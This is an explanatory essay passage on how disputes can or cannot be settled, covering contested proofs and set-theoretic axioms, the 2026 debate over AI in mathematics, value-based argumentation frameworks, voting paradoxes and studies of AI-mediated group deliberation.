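In 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix spent a week in Kyoto discussing Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture with him. They concluded that one step, Corollary 3.12 in the third of his four papers, had a gap that no small change could repair. Mochizuki replied that they had oversimplified his theory by treating several copies of an object as identical when he needed to keep them apart. A journal that he edits published the papers in 2021, though he took no part in the decision. Most number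 theorists outside his circle remained unconvinced. Kirti Joshi later proposed a repair, which both Mochizuki and Scholze rejected. By late 2025 Mochizuki was recommending the proof assistant Lean as a way to end the dispute, but nobody had yet produced a Lean version of the proof.

Both sides accept the same logic and standard axioms, so this dispute could end as the question about Alpöge's proof did. If independent checkers accepted a Lean version of Corollary 3.12, with definitions that both sides recognised, Scholze and Stix would have to concede. A failed attempt would be less decisive, because Mochizuki could say that whoever wrote it had misread him. A proof of the abc conjecture by another route would not show whether Mochizuki's argument was valid.

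### A question the standard axioms leave open

The continuum hypothesis is about the sizes of infinite sets. Two sets have the same size if there is a way to pair off their members with none left over. By this standard, there are as many even numbers as whole numbers, since 1 pairs with 2, 2 with 4, and so on.

In the 1870s Georg Cantor proved that there are more real numbers, the points on a line, than whole numbers. His best-known argument starts by supposing that someone has listed all the decimals between 0 and 1. Write down a new decimal whose first digit differs from the first digit of the first number, whose second digit differs from the second digit of the second number, and so on. The new decimal differs from every number on the list, so the list was incomplete. (A small precaution is needed for numbers that have two decimal forms, such as 0.5 and 0.4999….)

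The continuum hypothesis is that no set has more members than there are whole numbers but fewer than there are points on a line. Cantor proposed it in 1878 but never managed to prove it, and Hilbert put it first on his list of problems in 1900.

The standard axioms of set theory, ZFC, are enough for almost all ordinary mathematics. In 1938 Kurt Gödel showed that they don't refute the continuum hypothesis, assuming they don't contradict each other. He started with any universe of sets that obeys the axioms and built another, L, inside it in stages, adding at each stage only the sets that a formula can define from those already built. All the axioms are true in L, and so is the continuum hypothesis, so the axioms can't refute it.

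In 1963 Paul Cohen showed that the axioms of set theory don't prove the continuum hypothesis either. His method, forcing, enlarges a universe of sets. Cohen added so many new real numbers that some sets were larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. The hard part was to add them without making any axiom false or two different infinite sizes equal.

Euclid's axiom about parallel lines is true on a flat plane but false in certain curved spaces where his other axioms hold, so those axioms can neither prove nor disprove it.

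In 2019 Jesse Michael Han and Floris van Doorn completed a computer-checked proof, written in Lean, that ZFC neither proves nor refutes the continuum hypothesis.

Anyone who wants an answer therefore has to add an axiom, and different additions give opposite answers. One candidate, V = L, is that every set is in Gödel's universe L. Another, Martin's Maximum, is roughly that if forcing of certain kinds could add a particular sort of object, an object of that sort already exists. It implies that there is exactly one size between the whole numbers and the line. So there are two valid arguments:

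- V = L. If V = L, the continuum hypothesis is true. So it is true.
- Martin's Maximum holds. If it holds, the continuum hypothesis is false. So it is false.

Lean could check both. At most one of them is sound, but no amount of checking will show which.

### How mathematicians argue for axioms

Mathematicians give reasons for axioms. Gödel described two kinds in *What Is Cantor's Continuum Problem?* (1947), and the philosopher Penelope Maddy discussed them as intrinsic and extrinsic support in *Believing the Axioms* (1988).

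Intrinsic support for an axiom comes from the idea of a set itself. Anyone who understands that idea will probably agree that two sets with exactly the same members are the same set. Some set theorists also find it natural that the process of forming sets should never stop early, and take this as a reason to believe in "large cardinals", infinite sets so big that ZFC can't prove they exist.

Extrinsic support for an axiom comes from its consequences. Gödel thought that even an axiom that wasn't obvious might have so many verifiable consequences, and solve so many problems, that mathematicians would have to accept it as physicists accept a well-established theory. Large cardinal axioms are the usual example. ZFC doesn't determine whether every set in a certain family of definable sets of real numbers has a well-defined length. They all do if large enough cardinals exist, but some don't if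 V = L. Assuming that these cardinals exist also settles many other questions about the sets, and the answers fit together well.

Dana Scott proved in 1961 that V = L also rules out many large cardinals. Maddy argues that set theorists should prefer axioms that allow as many kinds of mathematical structure as possible, and rejects V = L as too restrictive. Most set theorists seem to agree. But someone who favors V = L can reply that it is simple and answers nearly every question that ZFC leaves open, including Cantor's.

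Kuhn's astronomers also weighed shared virtues differently, but they could wait to see whose theory predicted the planets' motions better. Set theorists can test some axioms in a more limited way. If an axiom about enormous sets implies a statement about whole numbers, they can check particular cases by calculation or try to prove the statement from weaker axioms. If the statement is false, the axiom must be rejected, but the continuum hypothesis cannot be tested this way.

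### Whether the continuum hypothesis has an answer

Gödel hoped that large cardinals would settle the continuum hypothesis. In 1967 Azriel Levy and Robert Solovay showed that the ones people had proposed could not, because forcing can make the hypothesis true or false while leaving those cardinals in place.

The set theorist Hugh Woodin has looked for a different kind of axiom to settle the continuum hypothesis. In 2001 he argued that the hypothesis was false. He favoured an axiom that answers a large class of questions about sets in a way that forcing can't change, and which implies that there is a size between that of the whole numbers and that of the line. By about 2010 he was pursuing another candidate, V = Ultimate L, which would make the hypothesis true. It is meant to combine the orderly structure of Gödel's L with the large cardinals that L excludes. Woodin turned to it after finding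 that a universe of this kind, if built to include one particular large cardinal, would also include the stronger known ones. But the case for it depended on conjectures he had not proved.

Woodin's change of direction shows that arguments can move an expert from one axiom to an opposing one. But he supported each axiom for its consequences, so neither was a starting point in the strict sense. He believed throughout that there is an answer to find.

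In *The Set-Theoretic Multiverse* (2012), Joel David Hamkins argues that there are many universes of sets, each as real as the others, and that the continuum hypothesis is true in some and false in others. He considers the question of the hypothesis already settled, because mathematicians know in great detail how to make it true or false by moving from one universe to another.

Hamkins also argues that the kind of solution Gödel wanted, a new axiom that is obviously true and decides the continuum hypothesis, is no longer possible. Set theorists have worked for decades in universes where the hypothesis holds and in others where it fails, and both seem to them perfectly good for doing mathematics. If someone proved that a proposed axiom excluded one kind of universe, set theorists would stop finding the axiom obvious.

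This argument is persuasive about axioms that rest only on intuition. It is weaker against extrinsic support, since mathematicians can accept an axiom for its consequences even if it never seems obvious. People who believe in a single universe also deny that Cohen's method leads to another real universe. They can treat the enlarged universe as a useful model inside the real one, much as a map of an imaginary country is a real map.

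If Hamkins is right, people who assert the continuum hypothesis and people who deny it may each be correctly describing a different universe of sets. But he and Woodin still disagree about whether one universe is special, and ZFC doesn't settle that either.

### How the axiom of choice became standard

An earlier dispute over an axiom did end. In 1904 Ernst Zermelo used the axiom of choice to prove that it is possible to put any set in an order in which every non-empty part has a first member. According to this axiom, if you have any collection of non-empty sets, there is a set that contains one member chosen from each. (The sets must not overlap.)

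Choosing one member from each nonempty set is trivial for a finite collection of sets. Bertrand Russell's example of infinitely many pairs of socks shows why it is less obvious that this can be done for an infinite collection. With shoes, you can always take the left one from each pair, but with identical socks there is no rule for choosing.

Émile Borel, René Baire and Henri Lebesgue objected in letters published in 1905 that an infinite set of choices made without a rule was not a proper mathematical object. Jacques Hadamard replied that something can exist even if nobody can describe it. They disagreed about what it takes for a mathematical object to exist, and checking Zermelo's proof could not resolve that.

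In 1908 Zermelo argued that mathematicians needed the axiom of choice and that it was self-evident, since they had been using it for years without noticing. His critics needed it too. Lebesgue was one of them, and his theory of length and area relies on a weak form of the axiom at several points. Over the next few decades, mathematicians found that they needed the axiom to prove many basic theorems in algebra and analysis.

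The axiom of choice has a consequence that many people found absurd. In 1924 Stefan Banach and Alfred Tarski used it to prove that a solid ball can be divided into finitely many pieces and reassembled into two balls of the original size. The pieces are so irregular that they can't be assigned a volume, so the result doesn't contradict the rule that rearranging pieces preserves their total volume. But someone who already doubted the axiom could take the result as a reason to drop it.

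In 1938, Gödel showed that the axiom of choice is true in L, the constructible universe, so adding it to the other standard axioms of set theory can't create a contradiction that wasn't already there. Cohen showed in 1963 that the other axioms don't imply it, so the dispute can't be settled by proving it from them. By then, most mathematicians were using it routinely. Some still avoid it on principle, and others point out where they use it, but it no longer divides the profession.

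The dispute over the axiom of choice seems to have ended mainly because the axiom was useful. Without it, mathematicians would have lost theorems they wanted, and the strange sets it implies rarely interfered with their work. This gave later mathematicians a reason to adopt the axiom, but it didn't answer Borel's objection about existence. Usefulness also helps explain why mathematicians haven't settled the continuum hypothesis in the same way. Most of them can do their work without deciding whether it is true, so they have little to gain by adopting an axiom that settles it.

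A modern follower of Borel could accept every check of Alpöge's proof and still object that the list of axioms includes choice. The objection has no force for the Riemann hypothesis, which is equivalent to a statement about whole numbers. Gödel's L contains the same whole numbers as the universe he started from, so choice is never essential for proving a statement of that kind, although it may make the proof easier. People can therefore disagree about an axiom and still have to accept many of the theorems that others prove with it.

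### What proofs are for

In September 2026, mathematicians had a public dispute that was not mainly about proofs or axioms. Tao published a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, including himself, in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). It appeared three days after OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Howlett reports in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* that Tao had been publicly optimistic about AI in mathematics and had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI a few months earlier.

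The medallists accept that AI can solve major open problems. They object that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal, understanding. Supervisors, for example, give students problems mainly to develop their skills. When a person solved a famous problem, it was a sign of new ideas, and other mathematicians would discuss and simplify the solution for years, until a student could learn it from a textbook. The medallists fear that if companies produce answers faster than anyone can absorb them, this work will stop and nobody will pass the ideas on. They also complain that companies rush to announce solutions without explaining the methods or crediting earlier work.

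Thousands of mathematicians had signed the letter within a week, but Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, did not. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) agrees that people learn a lot from working on problems, even ones they fail to solve. When he was about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem by looking at the differences between successive cubes. He got nowhere with the theorem but later understood such sequences much better. He objects to naming one goal as primary. Some mathematicians solve problems in order to understand things, while others seek understanding in order to solve problems. Gowers thinks having both has been good for mathematics, and he doesn't want to tell many colleagues, or himself, that their temperament is wrong.

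Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) includes a sharper reply from Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind. Nguyen agrees that the true value of mathematics lies in understanding, but says that what counts as understanding keeps changing. Mathematicians already rely on theorems they don't fully understand, and no one person can take in the whole human proof of the classification of finite simple groups. Nguyen also thinks it is worth knowing that something is true even if nobody understands why. Nguyen's example is finding a ship's longitude, which was once a great scientific challenge and which nobody regrets leaving to satellites.

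The comparison with longitude works only for people who mainly want the answer. A navigator wants to know where the ship is and does not need to know how the device works. The medallists want to know why a theorem is true, so a correct answer without an explanation gives them only part of what they want. Mathematicians who want different things from a proof can talk past each other, much as Ruth and Owen did over the property tax.

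The other response, by M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, accepts the medallists' goal but criticises their own profession. For decades, universities and journals have rewarded people for producing papers, so Doğan finds it strange to blame machines for becoming very good at producing them. He thinks the medallists missed a chance to call for different rewards. Sanderson (2026) suggests one such reward in *If math is more than proof*. Mathematicians would get academic credit for new and compelling "motivated explanations", similar to the credit they have traditionally received for proving open problems.

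Some of this dispute is about facts. The medallists think large numbers of machine-made proofs could damage human understanding, while Nguyen expects mathematicians to learn to interpret the proofs and choose what is worth understanding. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is an early test of these predictions. If students can learn its main ideas from a textbook in ten years, the medallists' fear will look exaggerated. But they and Nguyen could still disagree about the proof's value on the day the checkers accepted it, when nobody understood it.

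## What formal tools can and cannot do in these disputes

A proof assistant can check what follows from a set of axioms, but people have to choose the axioms. Disputes about policy or morals usually offer no proof to check, because both sides have arguments that deserve some weight. Other formal tools suit these disputes better. Some work out which arguments a person can consistently accept, some show which disagreements affect a decision, and some combine people's opinions into one result. A useful assessment of each tool covers the input it needs, the result it gives, and what people can still dispute afterwards.

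### Arguments and attacks

In *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, Dung (1995) reduced a dispute to a set of arguments and a record of which ones attack which others. The model leaves out everything else, including what the arguments are about.

Suppose a man wants to hold a party outdoors (A). His sister objects that it will rain (B), and he replies that she read last week's forecast (C). C attacks B, and B attacks A. Nothing attacks C, so we accept it. That defeats B, so we can accept A too.

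A set of arguments is a defensible position if its members do not attack one another and together they attack every outside argument that attacks any of them. A defensible position is a "preferred extension" if no larger one contains it.

A dispute can have several preferred extensions, which are maximal defensible positions. If one person says that a shop is open and another says that it is closed, each argument attacks the other, and each forms a preferred extension by itself. If A attacks B, B attacks C, and C attacks A, the only defensible position is to accept none of them. Accepting A means rejecting B, but only B attacks C, so nothing is left to defend A against C. Bench-Capon, in *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks*, calls a dispute resoluble if it has exactly one preferred extension.

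In Dung's model, an attack succeeds unless another argument defeats the attacker. This makes sense for questions of fact but less so for choices. *Abstract Argumentation and Values* (Bench-Capon and Atkinson, 2009) gives an example in which Trevor wants to fly to a conference in Paris because flying is quicker, and Katie wants to take the train because it is more pleasant. Katie can accept that flying is quicker and still take the train.

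### Adding values and audiences

Bench-Capon therefore gives each argument a value that it promotes, such as speed or comfort, and describes an audience by how it ranks the values. An attack can now fail, according to this rule:

> A defeats B for an audience if A attacks B and the audience does not prefer B's value to A's.

If both arguments promote the same value, the attack succeeds.

Suppose A attacks B and B attacks C. A promotes a value we can call red, and B and C promote another, blue.

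- **An audience that prefers red:** A defeats B. Nothing else attacks C, so the audience accepts A and C.
- **An audience that prefers blue:** A's attack on B fails. B defeats C, because they promote the same value, so the audience accepts A and B.

Both audiences accept argument A, which makes it "objectively acceptable". Arguments B and C are "subjectively acceptable" because some audiences accept them and others don't. An argument that no audience can accept is indefensible.

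Everyone accepts A here because nothing attacks it. But suppose C also attacks A, so that the attacks form a cycle. Without values, nobody could accept any of the three arguments. With values, both audiences still accept A. For the audience that prefers red, C's attack on A fails. For the audience that prefers blue, B survives A's attack and defeats C, so C's attack no longer counts against A.

People with opposite rankings may therefore agree or disagree, depending on how the arguments fit together. Bench-Capon, in *Agreeing to Differ*, compares two rings of four arguments, in which A attacks B, B attacks C, C attacks D, and D attacks A. Only the values differ:

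| Values of A, B, C and D | Audience that prefers red | Audience that prefers blue |
|---|---|---|
| Red, blue, red, blue | Accepts A and C | Accepts B and D |
| Red, red, blue, blue | Accepts A and C | Accepts A and C |

In the first ring the two audiences agree about nothing, and in the second they agree about everything.

Bench-Capon also proves that each audience has exactly one preferred extension, which is never empty, as long as no ring of attacks consists entirely of arguments with the same value. In a ring with two or more values, some argument must attack one whose value the audience ranks higher, so that attack fails and the ring breaks. Once every ring has broken, at least one argument has no successful attacker. The audience accepts all such arguments, rejects whatever they defeat, and repeats the process with the rest.

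It is quick to work out whether one audience accepts an argument. Finding out whether every possible audience accepts it may require checking every ranking of the values involved. Five values have 120 possible rankings, and ten have more than 3.6 million. Atkinson and Bench-Capon report in *Value-based Argumentation* that this problem belongs to a class with no known method that is always fast. In practice, many disputes involve only two or three values.

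### Hal's insulin

Bench-Capon's main example is a case that the legal philosophers Jules Coleman and George Christie had discussed. Hal, a diabetic, loses his insulin through no fault of his own. He hurries to the house of Carla, another diabetic, finds she is out, and takes some of her insulin to save his life. Was Hal justified, and does he owe Carla compensation?

| Argument | Value | Attacks |
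|---|---|---|
| A: Hal may use Carla's property to save his life | Life | – |
| B: It is wrong to infringe someone's property rights | Property | A |
| C: Hal doesn't infringe Carla's rights if he compensates her | Property | B |
| D: Hal needn't pay, since nobody should die for being poor | Life | C |

With only the first three arguments, every audience accepts A and C, so Hal may take the insulin but must pay for it. Coleman seems to have held this view. Christie, who didn't want to insist on payment, added D.

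Everyone still accepts A, but for different reasons. People who put life first think saving a life outweighs Carla's property rights, while people who put property first think compensation protects those rights. They now disagree about payment, because D defeats C only for people who put life first.

The model can also show which new arguments would be useless. Someone who wants Hal to pay might add that poverty is no excuse for theft. That argument promotes property, so it can't defeat D for people who put life first, and people who put property first already think Hal should pay.

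An objection based on life is more powerful. Suppose someone argues that Hal put Carla's life at risk (F). This attacks A, the argument for saving Hal's life, and the only reply so far is C, that compensation would protect her. People who put life first must reject A, because for them C's attack on F fails. A then succeeds only with people who care more about property than life. This odd result arises partly because the model records that A and F both concern life, but not that Hal would probably die while Carla may be in little danger.

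Bench-Capon resolves it by adding a fact, that Carla has plenty of insulin. He treats fact as a value that every audience must rank first, because letting preferences outrank facts would be wishful thinking. The fact defeats F, and everyone accepts A again. But if somebody disputes how much insulin Carla has, the two factual claims attack each other and the ranking of values can't decide between them. Bench-Capon advises settling the facts before trying to persuade anyone.

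### What the model takes for granted

Someone has to supply the arguments, the attacks and the values, and people can disagree about all of them. For example, a critic of Christie's argument D could say that even if a poor man needn't pay for the insulin, it doesn't follow that a rich one needn't. Bench-Capon's model assumes that the parties already agree on which arguments to consider and which attack which.

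Atkinson and Bench-Capon list 17 questions a critic could ask about a proposal, such as whether the action has a side effect that harms another value, or whether other people could prevent the expected result. The list is some help with finding arguments, but it doesn't determine which answers to accept.

It can also be unclear which value an argument promotes. In an English case of 1707, Keeble lured ducks to a pond he rented and shot them to sell. Another man scared them away out of malice, and the court found for Keeble. Some researchers who have modelled the case think Keeble won because he was doing economically useful work, while others think he won because he was on his own land. The two readings would give different results for someone who kept ducks on his land only for fun.

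The model records how an audience ranks values, but not how strongly it prefers one to another or how much of a value is at stake. An argument for a tiny gain in equality can therefore defeat one for a huge gain in enterprise. The weighting calculation for taxes avoids this, but it requires numbers that people may find hard to give.

Above all, the model doesn't determine the ranking. Atkinson and Bench-Capon say that the listener's ranking is the one that counts when one person tries to persuade another. When people have to decide something together, no one's ranking has priority, so they need to find one that everybody can accept.

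Bench-Capon and Atkinson illustrate persuasion with the British Conservatives' cuts in income tax for high earners in the 1980s. Party members liked the argument that people deserve to keep what they earn. Most voters didn't pay the higher rates, so the party told them that the benefits would "trickle down" to everyone. Bench-Capon and Atkinson conclude that this persuaded the country, because Margaret Thatcher twice won re-election. Her re-election is weak evidence, since people had many other reasons for voting as they did. The trickle-down argument also makes a factual claim, which could be false even if it appeals to the audience.

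Bench-Capon's main results are theorems, so they don't need experiments to confirm them. But they don't show that real opponents who draw up such a model are more likely to agree.

### Argument maps

An argument map is a diagram with the disputed claim at the top and the reasons for and against it underneath. Lines connect each reason to the claim it supports or attacks, and premises that work only in combination share a line. People enter the arguments they already have, and the map shows which claims depend on which. It can reveal that a premise is missing, or that two people who both oppose a tax rely on contradictory assumptions.

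An argument map doesn't show whether a premise is true or how much a reason should count. Two people can agree on every box and line and still disagree about which side has the better case. Unlike Bench-Capon's model, an ordinary map has no rule for working out which arguments survive.

There is some evidence that argument mapping improves reasoning. Simon Cullen, Adam Elga and two colleagues reported in 2018 that Princeton students who spent a semester mapping arguments improved more on a test of logical reasoning than students who didn't take the course. The researchers hadn't assigned students to the course at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The test also measured how well students understood arguments, not whether opponents resolve more of their dispute when they have a map of it.

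### Sensitivity analysis

When people score options on several weighted criteria, they can vary the scores and weights in a sensitivity analysis to see when the highest-scoring option changes.

Suppose a town must either repair an old bridge or build a new one. Everyone gives repair 8 out of 10 for cost and 6 for safety, and a new bridge 4 for cost and 9 for safety. They disagree about how much weight safety should have, with opinions ranging from 0.6 to 0.75, and cost gets the rest. The new bridge has the higher total score whenever safety has a weight above about 0.57, so everyone should prefer it and they could stop arguing about the weights.

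Now suppose an engineer thinks a repaired bridge would be safer than people assumed and deserves an 8 for safety. Repair then wins unless safety has a weight above 0.8, so everyone should prefer it. Changing a safety score they had all accepted settles the choice despite their different weights, so inspecting the bridge would help them more than arguing about values.

This calculation can save people a lot of pointless argument, but its usefulness depends on what they put in. An analyst who tests safety scores only between 5 and 7 will miss the engineer's case. Changing one number at a time can also miss the effect of changing two together. People may also object to the list of criteria, or refuse to let low cost make up for any loss of safety. The calculation reliably finds where the best option changes, but only a separate study can show whether people who see the result stop arguing about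 the weights.

### Double cruxes

The Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that runs workshops on reasoning, teaches people who disagree to look for a "double crux". This is another claim they disagree about, where either person would change their mind about the original question if they were wrong about the claim.

For example, Mia wants schools to ban phones because she thinks a ban would improve pupils' results. Jon opposes a ban because he thinks it wouldn't. If each would change sides if proved wrong about results, that question is a double crux, and they can look at the research together.

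They may not find one. Mia may also think that a ban would reduce bullying, and either benefit might be enough for her to support it. In that case neither is a crux on its own, although she would change her mind if she were wrong about both. Or Jon may think that parents should decide, whatever happens to results. They would still disagree, but Mia would have learned that more research on results won't persuade him.

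The method also relies on people knowing what would change their minds, and some participants in the AI-risk study were wrong about this. The study does not show whether looking for cruxes works better than ordinary discussion.

### Why the rule for combining rankings can be disputed

A council that wanted to use Bench-Capon's model as a group would need a single ranking of values. It might try to get one by voting. Suppose it has three members:

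| Member | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Equality | Enterprise | Liberty |
| Ben | Enterprise | Liberty | Equality |
| Cal | Liberty | Equality | Enterprise |

Ana and Cal prefer equality to enterprise, Ana and Ben prefer enterprise to liberty, and Ben and Cal prefer liberty to equality. The majority preferences form a circle, so the group has no ranking of the three values, although each member has a consistent one.

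Arrow's theorem, which Okasha applied to the choice of scientific theories, shows that other rules can't avoid such problems entirely. With three or more options, any rule that meets Arrow's other conditions must always follow the same person's preferences.

The council's rankings help explain why. Suppose a rule meets those other conditions. Call a set of people decisive if the rule ranks one option above another whenever everyone in the set does, whatever everyone else prefers. The set of all voters is decisive, because the rule must match unanimous preferences. Take any decisive set with at least two members and split it into two parts. Suppose one part ranks the values as Ana does, the other ranks them as Ben does, and anyone outside the set ranks them as Cal does.

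Both parts prefer enterprise to liberty, so the rule must rank enterprise above liberty. It must then do one of two things:

- If it ranks equality above liberty, it is following Ana's part against everyone else.
- If it doesn't, it must rank enterprise above equality, so it is following Ben's part against everyone else.

The rule ranks two options only by how people rank those two, so the same part of the decisive set gets its way on that pair whenever people divide this way. A further step in the proof shows that this part gets its way on every pair, whatever everyone else prefers, so it is itself a decisive set. We can keep splitting the decisive set like this until we reach one person who always gets their way.

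So any group that combines rankings has to give up at least one of the conditions, and its members may disagree about which. The choice can decide the result. Suppose nine people vote on a tax:

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Raise it | Keep it | Cut it |
| 3 | Cut it | Keep it | Raise it |
| 2 | Keep it | Cut it | Raise it |

If the option with the most first choices wins, the voters raise the tax. If the top two options go to a runoff, they cut it, by five votes to four. If the winner must beat each of the other options head to head, they keep the tax as it is.

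Each side can defend the rule that suits it, so the argument about taxes may become an argument about voting. People can reduce this problem by agreeing on a rule before they know whom it will favour. The theorem is also less of an obstacle when opinions are less varied. If an odd number of voters each have a favourite tax rate and, on either side of it, prefer closer rates to more distant ones, one rate will always beat every other head to head. But as the council example shows, people's rankings of values needn't follow this pattern.

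### Agreeing on a decision without agreeing on the reasons

People can sometimes agree on what to do without combining their values. In the 1990s the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein called such cases "incompletely theorized agreements". One person may want to protect an endangered plant because she thinks God made humans responsible for nature, and another because the plant might contain a useful drug. They can support the same law without settling which reason is right. Sunstein thought that judges often do this, and that it lets people who disagree about fundamental questions live together with mutual respect.

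Rawls's overlapping consensus is similar, but it concerns the basic principles of a political system. Sunstein was more interested in particular decisions, which people can agree on while saying as little as possible about principles. Bench-Capon and Atkinson make the related point that people who want to promote different values may accept different arguments for the same action.

Such an agreement may not last when circumstances change. If chemists prove that the plant contains nothing useful, one of its defenders loses her reason for protecting it. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin also objected that judges can't always avoid theory, because a new case may force them to explain a principle they had taken for granted. Still, people who need to decide about one plant may not need an agreement that covers every plant.

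### Group statements written by AI

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, used language models to help people find statements they could endorse together. They called their system the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It works as follows:

1. About five people each write a private opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
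2. One model writes many possible group statements, and another predicts how each person would rank them.
3. The system combines these predictions as if they were votes, and shows the group the most successful statements.
4. The participants rank these statements and write criticisms of the winner, which the system uses to write new versions.
5. The participants rank the new versions and choose between the old winner and the new one.

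In one experiment, one member of each of 75 groups acted as a human mediator and could earn a bonus for writing a statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The human mediators were not professionals. Their statements were also shorter on average, but people still endorsed the machine's statements more strongly after Tessler and colleagues adjusted for length.

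Using the machine also brought people's opinions closer together. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement by the gap between the percentages on each side, so a group that split 80 to 20 scored 60. The average score rose by about eight points. In one set of groups, the share of unanimous groups rose from 23% to 39%. In a separate set, people read and rated each other's opinions without a mediator, and their agreement didn't change. Opinions also converged on the questions where a human mediator had beaten the machine, so mediation itself may matter more than who does it.

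People could endorse a statement without changing their minds. They said their view hadn't changed after 60% of the discussions, and that it had moved towards the group's opinion after 30%. Tessler and colleagues suggest that some people may endorse a statement because it fairly describes their disagreement. In an online assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the UK population, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, but opinions about Brexit didn't change.

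The system's designers also had to choose a rule for combining the predictions. According to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, an earlier version of the system tried several, from adding up everyone's satisfaction to considering only the least satisfied person. Suppose five people would rate one statement 9, 9, 9, 9 and 2, and another 7, 7, 7, 7 and 6. Adding up the ratings favours the first statement, while considering only the lowest rating favours the second. A participant who sees only the winning statement may not realise that anyone chose a rule.

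MINT's *Letter in Science (2025)* summarises a reply in which Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg argue that people may trust the machine because they misunderstand the choices behind its design. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes a more basic objection from a critic named Volpe, who argues that aiming for consensus may conflict with the purpose of deliberation. People who deliberate may come to understand their disagreement better without reducing it.

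Later experiments have tested other ways of using AI in group discussions. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) asked groups of three to discuss how to divide real money among charities. In their larger study, with 675 people, each group held one discussion without AI and two with an AI in the chat that either summarised what people said or asked questions.

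The AI didn't significantly increase agreement, though most people preferred having it. Many said it made the discussion more inclusive, yet turns in the conversation were no more equal than without it. It also seemed to affect where the money went. The women's charity on the list received 5.5 percentage points less when the AI asked questions and 3.8 points less when it summarised. Parisi and colleagues suspect that by repeating someone's unusual proposal, the AI can make it seem more important.

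This doesn't contradict the earlier results, because the AI had a different role. People talked to each other for only five minutes, and they had a reason to agree even without AI, since groups that agreed more had more influence over the donations. Agreement was already high, which left little room for improvement.

In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) used AI before the discussion instead. They randomly assigned 1,173 Americans to spend seven minutes answering an AI's questions about their views on a policy, writing down their thoughts alone, or watching an unrelated video. The participants then discussed the policy in groups of three.

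The groups that had talked to the AI had better discussions, scoring on average about 0.3 standard deviations higher for quality than the video groups. The benefit appeared in groups whose members disagreed at the start. Li and colleagues used the same language model to question the participants and score the discussions, although they checked a sample of its scores against human judgments. By the end, opinions had moved by about the same amount in all three conditions, between 0.73 and 0.79 points on a seven-point scale.
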